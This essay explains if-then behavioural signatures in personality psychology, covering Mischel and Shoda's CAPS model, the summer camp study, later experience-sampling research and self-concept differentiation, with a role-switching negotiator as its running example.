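# If-then behavioral signatures and role-bound character in people and AI agents

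## How the theory explains stable character in changing behavior

In personality psychology, an if-then signature is a person's stable pattern of responses to different types of situation: if A, then X; if B, then Y. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda built a theory of personality around these patterns in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995). They argue that a person's pattern stays the same even though their behavior can change a good deal from one situation to the next. The idea matters most for people whose conduct changes with their role. It now matters for AI agents too, because a company can use the same model to bargain with suppliers and to answer customers' questions.

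A negotiator is selling a warehouse for an owner who would take $800,000. She tells the buyer that the owner will never go below $900,000. Outside negotiations she is truthful with her colleagues, with her family and on her tax return, even when the truth puts her at a disadvantage. She may have one coherent character that responds to a real difference between bargaining and the rest of life, or her honesty may be unstable, giving way wherever she gains by lying, and someone happened to notice it while she was bargaining.

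Ordinary moral thinking leans towards calling such a character unstable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes virtues as dispositions that hold across a wide range of conditions, and gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Few people would call her honest, and the negotiator looks uncomfortably like her. (Philosophers dispute how much consistency a virtue requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* treats Mischel and Shoda's model as one of the positions that bear on the dispute.) Whether the two women really are alike depends on what produces their behavior, which a record of who lied to whom doesn't show.

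### The consistency puzzle

Most people are sure they have traits. When they call one friend punctual and another quarrelsome, they expect the description to hold next week and in other company. To measure this kind of consistency, researchers observed a group of people in two situations, scored how much of a behavior each person showed in each, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation measures cross-situational consistency, the degree to which people who show more of a behavior than others in one situation also do so in other situations. A high correlation means that people keep roughly the same rank in both situations, while a correlation of zero means that a person's rank in one gives no clue to their rank in the other.

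From the start, studies found low correlations between people's behavior in different situations. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, traces these disappointing results back to Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of schoolchildren. A year later, Theodore Newcomb published his records of 51 boys at a summer camp, whom he had followed through 21 situations to measure how extraverted each was. He collected daily answers to questions such as how much of the time a boy talked at table. The average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. Newcomb was shocked and eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

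Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Correlations between behavior in one situation and behavior in another seldom rose above .30 or .40, and he concluded that the idea of traits as broad dispositions was untenable. Most personality psychologists saw the book as an attack on their whole field. They argued for years over whether the person or the situation has more influence on behavior. The low correlations could not settle the question, because David Funder and Daniel Ozer later converted the effects of well-known situational experiments to the same scale and found that they were about the same size. It remained unclear whether nearly everyone is wrong about having a stable personality or researchers had been measuring the wrong kind of stability.

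The usual reply was to average behavior across situations. If behavior in single situations correlates weakly but positively, totals over many situations will correlate strongly with each other. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between two totals as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between single situations and *k* is the number of situations in each total. With Newcomb's .14 and 21 situations, the expected correlation is about .77. Averaging therefore establishes that some people are more sociable or more punctual overall than others, which is enough for many purposes.

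Averaging a person's behavior across situations assumes that the behavior of person *p* in situation *s* equals *m*(*s*) + *t*(*p*) + *e*, where *m*(*s*) is how people in general behave in that situation, *t*(*p*) is this person's constant level above or below them, and *e* is error. Anything peculiar to this person in this situation counts as error, and averaging over enough situations cancels it out. Mischel and Shoda in effect split *e* into noise and a part that, they claim, recurs whenever this person meets this type of situation and belongs to her personality as much as her average does. They compare a researcher who averages behavior to a meteorologist who studies only climate, and who knows that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles but has given up on explaining why the weather changes from day to day.

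Mischel gives an example of how averaging a person's behavior discards useful information. Two people are equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive towards people he has power over and unusually friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Anyone choosing a boss would want to know which was which. Mischel therefore counts two kinds of consistency. A person's profile across situations has an elevation, which is her average level relative to others, and a shape, which is where she rises above or drops below the usual level and which is lost in averaging.

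There is some evidence that people have their if-then pattern in mind when they call themselves consistent. Observers at Carleton College followed 63 students through classrooms, dormitories and the library over a semester and recorded how conscientiously each behaved, using behaviors and settings that other undergraduates had chosen as relevant. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data, they found that each of these students' patterns on some occasions correlated at nearly .5 with the same student's pattern on others, while the correlation for the rest was trivial. The finding is suggestive, but the reanalysis was done by the theory's own proponents. The self-described consistent students also behaved more steadily over time within each type of situation, so they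 may have been reporting that steadiness rather than any grasp of the whole pattern.

If the shapes of people's if-then profiles do recur, average behavior plus noise cannot explain them. Mischel and Shoda's main evidence that they recur comes from another summer camp. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* later called the existence of such stable variability "rather widely accepted". The remaining question was what sort of system inside a person would produce it.

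### How a fixed network produces changing behavior

Mischel and Shoda's answer is the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS. It is a network of mental representations, which they call units, joined by links of different strengths. The units come in five kinds:

- Encodings are the categories a person uses for herself, other people, events and situations, such as "threat" or "favor".
- Expectancies and beliefs concern how the social world works, what a given action will lead to, and whether she can carry it off.
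- Affects are feelings and emotions, including their bodily side.
- Goals and values are the outcomes she wants or wants to avoid, along with longer projects.
- Competencies and self-regulatory plans are the things she knows how to do, and her strategies for organizing what she does and for managing her own states.

Features of a situation, such as a raised voice or a request for a number, activate some units in the network, deactivate others and have no effect on the rest. Each active unit then makes the units it links to more active if the link is positive and less active if it is negative. Much of this happens at once, and activation can loop back to where it started. Mischel and Shoda give the example of a person waiting for the results of medical tests. She focuses on certain details of the scene, which activate the encoding "this is a threat to my health" and, with it, anxiety. The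 anxiety makes her look for more such details, and these strengthen the encoding. The sense of threat also activates a belief that she can do nothing about it, which increases her anxiety and leads her to expect bad news. The anxiety and expectation together activate defensive plans, which produce the behavior that others see. Her behavior then changes the situation, and with it the features she encounters next.

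In this model, people differ in how easily particular units come to mind. One man readily takes an ambiguous remark as an insult, while the thought hardly occurs to his neighbor. People also differ in how their units connect. Mischel and Shoda add this difference in organization to what earlier models of social thinking assumed, and they treat it as the core of personality. They note that the links describe how thoughts and feelings affect one another, not connections in the brain.

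Mischel and Shoda explain how stable character can produce changing behavior by distinguishing the structure of the personality system from its state. The structure consists of the units and the links between them, and it stays the same from day to day unless something like new learning or illness alters it. The state is the set of units active at a given moment, and it changes with the features of the situation. Behavior can therefore vary while the structure stays the same, just as a mathematical function gives different outputs for different inputs without itself changing.

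Suppose, for example, that two people ask the negotiator on the same afternoon how low a price the owner would accept.

The buyer asks across the table. It matters to her that his interests oppose the owner's and that he is asking for something bargainers do not normally give away, so she encodes the question as a move in the bargaining. This encoding activates two beliefs, that he does not expect a straight answer and that a straight answer would cost the owner $100,000. The first belief inhibits the guilt she would otherwise feel about a false statement. The second activates her goal of doing well by her client. With little to restrain it, that goal activates a script she has used many times, and she says $900,000.

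An hour later a colleague asks her the same question in the same words, because he has to draft the contract. The number hasn't changed, but he is on her side and will rely on her answer, so she encodes the question as a request for information. This activates the beliefs that he expects the truth and that a false figure would mislead him. Those beliefs activate discomfort at the thought of deceiving him and the goal of being someone whose word can be trusted, and both inhibit the bargaining script. She says $800,000. No link in her network has changed between the two conversations. If she had told the buyer the truth, that would be some reason to suspect that something in her had changed.

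This network is made up, and one could as easily make up a worse one, in which the main link runs from "he can't check this" to the script for lying. That link would activate at the bargaining table because buyers can rarely check an owner's limit. A woman with that network would have a structure just as fixed. CAPS gives each person her own network and prescribes very little about its layout, so one can find a network to fit almost any behavior after the fact. The theory is tested only when someone predicts the pattern and then looks for it on new occasions.

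Mischel and Shoda describe men who are highly sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be more tender and attentive than most at the start of a relationship, or when his partner is about to leave, but coercive or violent when she pays attention to someone else. On their theory, one person can have "contradictory facets that are equally genuine", so they ask whether his caring and his cruelty might be two scripts that serve the same goal, rather than which of the two is the real man. The same question applies to the negotiator, whose bluff and candor may both come from a wish to do right by those who depend on her. But a character can be coherent in the theory's sense and still be very bad, since the violent man's pattern is also stable and intelligible and comes from a single organized system.

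### What the simulations established

To check whether a fixed network would yield a stable and distinctive pattern, Mischel and Shoda wrote a computer program that simulated 100 hypothetical people. Each person had four mediating units, which stood for thoughts and feelings, and a fifth unit for a behavior, which they labeled friendly. The program exposed everyone to 15 situations. Each situation contained two of six possible features, and the 15 situations covered every pair.

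The simulated people differed in the strength and sign of their links. For each person, the program drew each link's weight at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and then kept it fixed. A mediating unit added up its inputs from the features that were present and switched on if the total was positive. The units that were on then passed their own weights to the behavior unit. At this last step, the program added a random disturbance, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to represent everything unpredictable in human behavior.

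Mischel and Shoda give the weights for Person 1, one of their hypothetical people. In the situation that contains features 3 and 4, the first, third and fourth mediating units switch on. Their links to friendly behavior have weights of 0.20, 1.07 and 0.55, which add up to 1.82 before the random disturbance. In the situation that contains features 1 and 5, the second and fourth units switch on, and their links have weights of −0.56 and 0.55, which add up to −0.01. Person 1 is therefore very friendly in the first situation and indifferent in the second, although the weights are the same in both.

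The program ran every person through all 15 situations twice, and Mischel and Shoda correlated each person's first profile with the second. The correlation averaged .66 and was above .20 for 90 of the 100 people. A few people had hardly any stable pattern. For example, the two profiles of Person 5 in the appendix correlated at only .13.

Some stability was bound to appear between the two runs because the programmers kept the weights the same, and its size depended on how much noise they chose to add, as they point out. The simulation therefore cannot show that human beings contain such networks, or that human patterns should be about as stable as .66. It does show that a network of this kind is sufficient to produce individual patterns that survive a fair amount of noise. Some of the simulated people were also friendlier overall than others, and their behavior correlated positively across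 situations, although nothing in the program represented general friendliness. Differences in average level, which are trait psychologists' main evidence, can therefore arise from the links alone, without a person having any internal quantity of friendliness.

The program was far simpler than the theory in one important respect. Activation ran only from features to mediating units to behavior, so the program had no loop like the one between threat and anxiety in the patient who waits for her results. Shoda, LeeTiernan and Mischel (2002), in *Personality as a Dynamical System*, simulated networks whose units act on one another until the network settles into a stable state. These networks had a limited number of stable states, and situations fell into groups according to the state each one led to. Situations that differed in their details could therefore have the same effect, even though nobody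 had grouped them beforehand.

### Labels, psychological situations and roles

The theory depends on how one defines the situation after the "if". Most of the early studies used places and activities, such as the dining hall, the woodworking session, and the arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations and think they partly explain the poor results. A boy may be teased at one table in the dining hall and welcomed at the next. If he lashes out only when teased, his behavior "in the dining hall" will look erratic because that label covers both situations. Even if he did behave consistently in that hall, knowing this would be of little use anywhere else.

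A psychological situation is one defined by the features that matter to the person acting. "The other side expects me to hide my lowest price" is an example. It can arise at a car dealer's, a market stall, or an office, and someone who knows how a negotiator responds to it can predict her behavior in places where nobody has watched her. "At work" is only a label, since a day at work includes comforting a colleague, reporting to the boss, and waiting for the elevator. The features need not be visible to an onlooker. If milk is spilled on two boys in a cafeteria line, and one sees an accident while the other sees an insult, then on Mischel and Shoda's account they are in different situations. Moods can also be features, and some people's patterns include conditions such as "when lonely".

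A situation that exists partly in someone's head is hard to observe. One way to study it is to ask people to rate the situations they are in. *Situation Change* reports such ratings on eight characteristics, including duty, adversity, sociality and deception. For the 57 people in one of its data sets, sociality varied most from situation to situation and adversity least, so two hours that a diary would record under the same heading can differ widely on the characteristics that matter. One weakness of this method is that the ratings come from the same person whose behavior they should explain.

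Researchers can also use ratings of this kind to test whether people respond differently to what they themselves perceive as the same feature. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* compared such ratings with people's momentary behavior and feelings on the Big Five, the standard five broad personality traits. In the laboratory, 28 of 40 links between a perceived feature and a momentary state differed from person to person. The other 12 involved adversity, mating and deception, which were unlikely to arise in a structured video call between two people of the same sex. In daily life, all 45 links differed between people. But the study also traced a meaningful part of these differences to plain facts about who was present, where people were, and what they were doing. Labels for situations are therefore informative because certain features tend to occur in certain places, and a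 prediction based on the label fails when a place doesn't have its usual features.

Roles fall somewhere between the two. A role is a class of situations joined by shared expectations about how whoever occupies it will act. A nurse's shift contains hundreds of different moments, and they are all part of nursing because patients, doctors and the nurse herself expect certain things of her throughout. This is close to what Mischel calls a functional equivalence class, a set of situations so alike for a person that her behavior stays stable within it. But the boundaries of an equivalence class depend on her own network rather than on shared expectations, so it may divide one role into several classes or group it with something quite different.

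So "she misleads people when negotiating" describes a role-bound disposition, a stable tendency that appears only while she is in the role, but it leaves out the trigger, the feature of the situation that sets the behavior off. Several features are present whenever she negotiates with a buyer: he expects her to conceal her limit, he is her opponent, she is acting for a principal (the owner she bargains for), and a false statement could be profitable and is unlikely to be discovered. Because these features occur together in ordinary negotiations, an observer with ten years of records from such negotiations could not tell which one triggers her behavior.

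Other cases would show what triggers her to mislead. Suppose the warehouse roof leaks and the buyer asks about it. He expects bargainers to hide their limits, but not to lie about roofs. If her trigger is the shared expectation of concealment, she will tell him about the leak. If the presence of an opponent is enough, she will deny it, and she will probably also mislead a rival for promotion, even though they aren't bargaining. If she is moved by loyalty to a principal, she may lie about the owner's roof but be scrupulous when she sells her own car. If her trigger is money with little risk of discovery, she will lie about the roof and eventually pad her expenses, and she has kept her reputation for honesty outside negotiations only because she has rarely had such a chance there. Until the buyer asks about the roof, all four versions of her fit the description "misleads when negotiating, truthful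 otherwise."

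## The summer camp study that found stable if-then patterns

We need to establish that the negotiator has a pattern of lying before we can ask what triggers it. She may have misled one buyer in a bad week and never done it again. Establishing a pattern takes many observations of the same person in the same types of situation, which are slow and expensive to collect. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright collected them for children at a residential summer camp and published their main results in 1994. Mischel later called the camp findings "perhaps the strongest evidence" that if-then signatures are stable. He was judging his own work, though the study does rest on an unusual amount of direct observation.

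### How the researchers chose the situations

The children were 7 to 13 years old. The camp was also a treatment program for behavior problems, particularly aggression and difficulty with self-control. Over six weeks, trained observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours and tried not to intrude. In their 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda retell the study and give results for verbal aggression, physical aggression, compliance, whining and prosocial talk (roughly, friendly or considerate talk).

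Newcomb had sorted his campers' behavior by place and activity. The new team wanted to sort it by psychological situation, so they first had to learn which features of a situation mattered to these children. They asked children and staff to describe certain campers so fully that the interviewer would know each child as well as they did. People hedged their descriptions with phrases like "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers took these phrases from the recordings and grouped them by similarity. Two features stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or another child. The researchers then picked five events that observers could record objectively and that happened all over the camp:

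- A peer teased, provoked or threatened the child.
- An adult warned the child.
- An adult gave the child "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity.
- A peer approached the child in a friendly way.
- An adult praised the child.

The "if" half of each pattern came from how campers and staff explained one another's behavior, and the "then" half came from observers who recorded what the child did. In much of the later research, both halves come from one person's self-reports.

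### How to calculate profile stability

Almost any child is more verbally aggressive when teased than when praised. If the researchers had used raw frequencies, most profiles would have had this same shape all summer, and the researchers would have learned about the effect of teasing but very little about any one child. They therefore standardized the scores within each situation. They subtracted the average for all the children in that situation from each child's frequency, then divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the children spread around the average. A score of 0 means that the child behaved as children typically did in that situation, and a score of 1 means that his frequency was one standard deviation above the average.

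In a made-up example, campers insult someone an average of 30% of the times a peer teases them, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 4% of the times an adult praises them, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A boy who does so 40% and 6% of the time is one standard deviation above average in both situations. His standardized profile is therefore flat, even though he insults people much more often when teased than when praised.

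The researchers drew two non-overlapping sets of occasions from each child's record and computed a profile from each. The correlation between the two profiles is the child's profile stability. If each child had one level of aggressiveness and everything else were error, standardization would leave only error in the shape of the profile, and the errors in the two sets would be unrelated. Some children would have a positive correlation by chance and others a negative one, and the group mean would be about zero.

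An invented example with adults shows what the calculation detects. Two people have the same standardized scores for misleading others on a first set of occasions, but different scores on later ones.

| | Bargaining | Reporting to a boss | Talking with family | Filing taxes | Advising a friend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both people, first set | 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
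| Stable person, second set | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unstable person, second set | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Because every row averages zero, the correlation is the sum of the products of the two scores for each situation, divided by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares. For the stable person this gives 3.48 / √(4.10 × 3.04), or .99. For the unstable person it gives −0.86 / √(4.10 × 3.16), or −.24. Both people mislead others as much as the average person does on both sets of occasions, so their averages are the same. But the stable person misleads people when bargaining on both sets of occasions, while the unstable person does so when bargaining on the first set and misleads the boss on the second.

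The bargaining score accounts for most of the stable person's .99. It contributes 2.70 of the 3.48, and the correlation would stay above .92 no matter how one shuffled her other four scores on the second set. When someone's behavior stands out in a single role, a high profile stability mostly means that the same role stood out again, and it is little evidence that the rest of the pattern is real.

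The scores also measure how far someone departs from what is normal in each situation. If our negotiator misleads buyers as often as other negotiators do, she scores 0 for bargaining, however often that is. Her conduct still follows an if-then rule in the ordinary sense, but the camp researchers' method would not count that rule as part of her signature because it doesn't distinguish her from other negotiators.

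### What the camp records showed

The mean stabilities were all above zero. The researchers also calculated them for the three unpleasant situations alone: teasing, warnings and time out.

| Behavior | Five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

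Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, so the children hardly differed in that situation. All four means for the five situations were statistically significant, though the one for prosocial talk was small.

Restricting the comparison to the three unpleasant situations, teasing, warnings and time out, makes the test harder. A stable profile over all five situations might mean only that some children react worse than others to anything unpleasant, but that can't explain a stable pattern among these three. Mischel and Shoda describe the stabilities there as essentially as high as before. This is right for verbal aggression and compliance, but the stability for whining fell to almost nothing, and the figure for prosocial talk no longer differed significantly from zero. The children had fine-grained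 signatures for some kinds of behavior, but the study gives no good reason to extend the finding to every kind.

Mischel and Shoda illustrate the results for verbal aggression with two children. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult warned him, but below the norm when a peer approached him in a friendly way. Child 28 was furthest above the norm when a peer was friendly, but was not particularly aggressive when warned by an adult.

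Child 9's profile stability was .89, while Child 28's was .49, which is more representative because it is close to the group's mean of .47. But .49 is weak evidence that Child 28 in particular has a stable pattern. With only five situations, two unrelated profiles will correlate at .49 or higher about one time in five, and at .89 or higher about one time in fifty. The statistical case therefore rests on the mean across the whole group, which can be convincing evidence that stable patterns exist even when nobody can be sure which children have one.

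The prediction of zero also depends on a strict form of trait theory, in which a trait raises behavior equally in every situation. Suppose instead that teasing brings out differences in aggressiveness that praise doesn't. Aggressive children would then be above the norm, and placid children below it, mainly when teased. Each child's profile would tend to repeat, so mean stability would be positive even if no child had a personal pattern. This can't explain Child 9, because a single trait that shows more in some situations can't put the same child well above the norm in one and below it in another. Mischel says that such reversals of rank were systematic at the camp. But we can't tell from two illustrative children how much of the .47 comes from reversals and how much comes from a trait showing more in some situations.

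A critic could also turn Mischel's old argument against him. In 1968 he held that correlations of .30 or .40 were too low to support broad traits, and his own coefficients for all five situations run from .19 to .47. The two kinds of coefficient aren't quite comparable, since a consistency correlation compares many people and a profile correlation compares five scores of one child. Each profile also covers only part of a summer. If each set held half of a child's occasions, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that profiles from two whole summers would correlate at about .64 for verbal aggression and .32 for prosocial talk, provided the child didn't change. Even so, the coefficients are modest. They are good evidence against the claim the study set out to test, that only noise remains after averaging, but they would be an unreliable basis for predicting what a given child will do tomorrow.

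The same records showed the familiar low consistency across situations, since a child's aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict his aggression in another. Mischel and Shoda add that the more a person's behavior follows a stable if-then pattern, the less consistent we should expect it to be across situations. Someone who reliably ranks far above others in one situation and below them in another does not keep the same rank in both.

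The setting limits how far the result generalizes. All the children attended one camp for one summer and mostly dealt with the same peers and counselors. If one counselor gave Child 9 most of his warnings, the child's profile might reflect a feud with that counselor rather than a general response to warnings, and it would look just as stable. The children were also there because of behavior problems, so they may have had sharper patterns of aggression than most children. No camper had a professional role, owed loyalty to a client, or had been told that outsiders expected him to conceal things.

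### Students who thought themselves consistent

The reanalysis of the Carleton College data extends the evidence to young adults. It began with a 1974 proposal by the psychologists Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen, who suspected that consistency correlations were low because researchers had mixed people for whom a trait mattered with people for whom it didn't. They argued that people who saw themselves as consistent would show high consistency across situations. Their own data looked encouraging at first, but Mischel and Shoda report that the prediction eventually failed in those data, as it did at Carleton.

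Mischel and Shoda stress the profile stability of nearly .5 among the Carleton students who saw themselves as consistent, but the trivial figure for the other students matters as much. Many students said they were not consistently conscientious, and observers found no stable if-then pattern in them either. At least for conscientiousness, then, some people's variation may be mostly noise. This fits badly with Mischel's later suggestion that stable signatures are the rule. It also means we can't assume that someone has a signature just because their honesty varies.

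### Later studies of adults

In most later studies of if-then patterns, researchers repeatedly prompt people to rate their current situation and how they are behaving or feeling, rather than watching them in a handful of situations. They then estimate a slope for each person, called a contingency, such as how much her anxiety rises when a task becomes more demanding.

Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021), in *Personality dynamics at work*, studied 346 professionals from Australian organizations during a two-year training program. Practically everyone showed higher neuroticism, meaning more anxiety and other negative emotion, when tasks were more demanding. On scales from 0 to 100, neuroticism in the training sessions rose by an average of 0.27 points for each additional point of task demand, and for 95% of people this increase was between 0.07 and 0.47 points. Conscientiousness rose by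 an average of only 0.06 points, and people differed so widely that for some of them it fell as tasks became more demanding. If individual slopes follow a normal distribution, the reported variance implies that conscientiousness fell for roughly one person in three.

The participants also recorded their ordinary activities for three weeks. Their slopes in the training sessions correlated with their slopes in daily life at .34 for conscientiousness and .26 for neuroticism. The idea of a psychological situation implies that people should respond to demanding tasks in similar ways wherever they encounter them, and these correlations modestly support it. The average slope for conscientiousness also shrank by 0.02 with each of the program's five rounds of measurement, which would bring it to about zero by the fourth. An if-then pattern can evidently fade within two years, whether through training,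 habit or boredom.

The largest set of figures comes from Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*. They combined five studies of everyday life, with 952 participants and 32,052 reports, and related eight perceived characteristics of situations to people's momentary states on the Big Five. The average reliability of the slopes was .47, so slightly less than half of the measured variation between people reflected real differences. The average stability over a short period was .43, and that estimate already corrects for measurement error. Poor measurement therefore cannot be the only reason why people's slopes changed. (The .47 has nothing to do with the camp's .47 for verbal aggression. One is the reliability of slopes across people, and the other is the mean correlation between two profiles of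 the same child.)

Kuper and colleagues also found that these slopes had only weak and inconsistent links with people's average states, self-reported traits and happiness. We would expect this if contingencies are something that averages miss, but also if they matter little for how people's lives go. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found few effects when they used variability to predict other things.

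Nearly all of this work shares the weakness of self-ratings noted earlier. Someone who describes everything dramatically will report both a terrible meeting and terrible anxiety. Niclas Kuper raises the problem himself in *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the description of a project that the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2024. He writes that research on contingencies has relied almost exclusively on a single method at a time, often self-report. The project is meant to add other methods.

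Direct observation of adults is much rarer. In *Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009), observers recorded how youth baseball coaches treated their players when the team was winning, losing, or in a tied or close game. Most of the coaches had stable individual patterns in how they gave support and instruction. The players' opinions of a coach had little to do with how supportive or punitive he was overall, and more to do with when he was supportive or punitive. Support while winning and punishment while losing were both related to the players' attitudes, but punishment while winning and support while losing were not. The study is the closest adult counterpart to the camp because outsiders recorded what adults did in a role. But they only compared situations within that role, so the study doesn't show whether a coach who was harsh with a losing team was also harsh with his family after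 a bad day.

Averages are still useful. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), Diener and Larsen collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but people's mean levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Someone's average is therefore a good guide to how she will feel over the next month, but a poor guide to what has changed in her. Wright, one of the three camp researchers, later studied how children's experiences and their reactions to those experiences change, and he found that children with opposite patterns of change could look alike in their overall amount of change. For example, one boy may fight less because other children have stopped teasing him, and another because he has learned to put up with teasing. Counting fights would not distinguish the two boys,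 though only the second boy's if-then pattern has changed.

The camp observers counted insults and whining, and the later researchers mostly asked about moods and effort. Lying is harder to study with either method, because observers can't record a lie they don't notice and liars may not report their lies. A study by Conley and Saucier (2017), summarized in the Progress Focused blog article *Which characteristics of situations mainly evoke differences in how we behave?* (2020), provides indirect evidence. It compared six broad traits across 29 situations and found that honesty varied least from one situation to the next, while emotional stability and extraversion varied most. If that holds generally, a person who is truthful except when negotiating is more unusual than one who is outgoing at parties and silent in meetings. But the result concerns people in general, so it doesn't show how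 much a particular negotiator's honesty varies, or whether it varies in the same way each time.

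## People who differ from role to role, and whether that is a bad sign

If honesty varies less across situations than other traits do, the negotiator is unusual, and people may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with her. Psychologists have been testing a general form of this suspicion since at least 1961, when Jack Block asked people to describe how they behaved in eight of their relationships. He expected poor adjustment both in people who were the same with everyone and in people who changed depending on whom they were with. According to Baird's *Individual Differences in Within-Person Variability of Personality* (2003), the most changeable people were more poorly adjusted, but the most rigid were no worse off than people in the middle.

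Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993), in *The Divided Self*, studied this changeability as self-concept differentiation, the tendency to see oneself as having different personality characteristics in different social roles. Someone whose selves differ greatly may have specialized, with each self suited to its role, or may be fragmented, with no settled self behind them. They concluded that the evidence favored fragmentation. If they are right, the gap between the negotiator's two roles is a warning sign whatever its cause.

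### How to measure a divided self

Their student participants rated themselves on 60 attributes, first in general and then in each of five roles: student, friend, romantic partner, son or daughter, and worker. Each role thus has a profile of 60 ratings. For each participant, the researchers ran a principal components analysis, which finds the single pattern that explains as much of the variance in the five profiles as possible. The differentiation score is the percentage of variance that this pattern does not explain. Someone whose five profiles are perfectly correlated scores 0.

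A simpler calculation gives nearly the same differentiation score. Locke (2006), in *What Predicts Well-Being*, points out that the size of the first component is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *n* is the number of roles and *r* is the average correlation between the profiles of two roles. This is exact only when all the correlations are equal. If five profiles correlate at .60 on average, the first component is 3.4 out of a possible 5, or 68%, and the differentiation score is 32. The students in Baird's first study, who rated themselves in six roles, had an average score of 33, which also implies a correlation of about .60, so the typical student described much the same person in every role.

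Donahue and her coauthors tested college students and middle-aged women. In both groups, people with high differentiation were less well adjusted emotionally, for example more depressed, and tended to reject social norms. Among the women, these same characteristics at age 21 predicted higher differentiation more than 30 years later. Women who were dissatisfied with how they performed in their roles, or who often changed jobs and relationships, had higher differentiation nine years later.

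Distress in early adulthood came decades before differentiation was measured, so these results fit the view that troubled people come to see themselves as divided at least as well as they fit the view that a divided self makes people unhappy. On this evidence, differentiation could still be a useful warning sign, even if it doesn't cause the distress.

### Variation or inauthenticity

People may also behave differently in a role because they don't feel free in it. A teenager may be talkative with her friends but quiet with a boy she likes because she can't yet be herself with him. In *Trait Self and True Self* (1997), Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues suspected that cases like hers explained the link between differentiation and distress. In their view, variation harms people only when it takes them away from what feels authentic.

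They asked 193 students at the University of Rochester to rate themselves on 40 adjectives in the same five roles, and calculated differentiation as one minus the average correlation between roles. For each role, the students also rated five statements about authenticity, including "I have freely chosen this way of being" and "I am only this way because I have to be". Agreeing with the second lowered the authenticity score. Two weeks later, the students completed standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, stress, self-esteem and physical symptoms.

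The students described themselves as least extraverted and most neurotic in the student role, and as most extraverted and least neurotic as friends. Their extraversion ratings differed between these two roles by about one point per adjective on an eight-point scale. They were most conscientious as employees and least so as friends. But they largely kept their rank relative to one another across roles. The reliability of each trait across the five roles was between .83 and .92. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies that two single roles correlated at about .5 to .7, far above the .14 that Newcomb found at his summer camp. Newcomb used daily records of behavior, whereas these students summed up each role in one rating and rated all five in one sitting, which probably made them look more consistent than they were.

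The next table gives each measure's correlation with the five outcomes, and then its standardized weight when both measures are in the same regression.

| | Differentiation alone | Authenticity alone | Differentiation, with authenticity held constant | Authenticity, with differentiation held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | .34 | −.39 | .22 | −.25 |
| Depression | .37 | −.38 | .17 | −.29 |
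| Stress | .38 | −.41 | .21 | −.28 |
| Self-esteem | −.42 | .48 | −.21 | .35 |
| Physical symptoms | .34 | −.32 | .22 | −.19 |

Students who differed more between roles tended to feel less authentic (the two measures correlated at −.61), so each measure has a much smaller weight when both are used together to predict the outcomes. Authenticity has the larger weight for four of the five outcomes, but how much students differed between roles still predicts all five, which the researchers had not expected.

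The result was much clearer within single roles. Students were more satisfied in the roles where they felt more authentic, and this held for all five roles. Once the researchers took authenticity into account, students who were more like their general selves in a role were no more satisfied in it, and in the student role they were slightly less satisfied.

A second study of 116 students also measured how much the demands of each pair of roles conflicted. When authenticity and this conflict were included in the same regression, differentiation significantly predicted only one of five outcomes, physical symptoms. Sheldon and colleagues still treated authenticity, conflict and differentiation as separate contributors to well-being, because most of the remaining weights were in the expected direction. They left open why differentiation should matter at all.

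Inauthenticity predicts distress better than variation across roles does, though part of its advantage may come from the questionnaire. One of the five authenticity items, "I feel tense and pressured in this part of my life", is close to asking about stress and anxiety directly, so it would be surprising if the answers did not predict scores for both. The data are also correlational, so contented people may just find it easier to see what they do as freely chosen.

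On this account, the negotiator should be fine, however different she is at home, as long as she regards her bargaining as her own. She might, for example, see a bluff as part of a craft that she chose and is good at. The theory predicts trouble for a colleague who bluffs just as often, but because his employer insists on it.

### What the differentiation score mixes together

Baird raised the more basic objection that the differentiation score measures more than variation between roles. For example, two hypothetical people might rate themselves from 1 to 8 on four adjectives.

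| | Cheerful | Talkative | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, with friends | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann, at work | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Beth, with friends | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Beth, at work | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

At work, both women are one point less cheerful and one point more careless, but otherwise the same. Yet Ann's two profiles correlate at .98 and Beth's at .71, so Beth's score of .29 is about fifteen times Ann's .02. The score depends on how much a person's ratings vary between adjectives as well as between roles, and Beth describes herself in milder terms. Baird gives an example in which two people who change equally little between roles score about 6 and 30.

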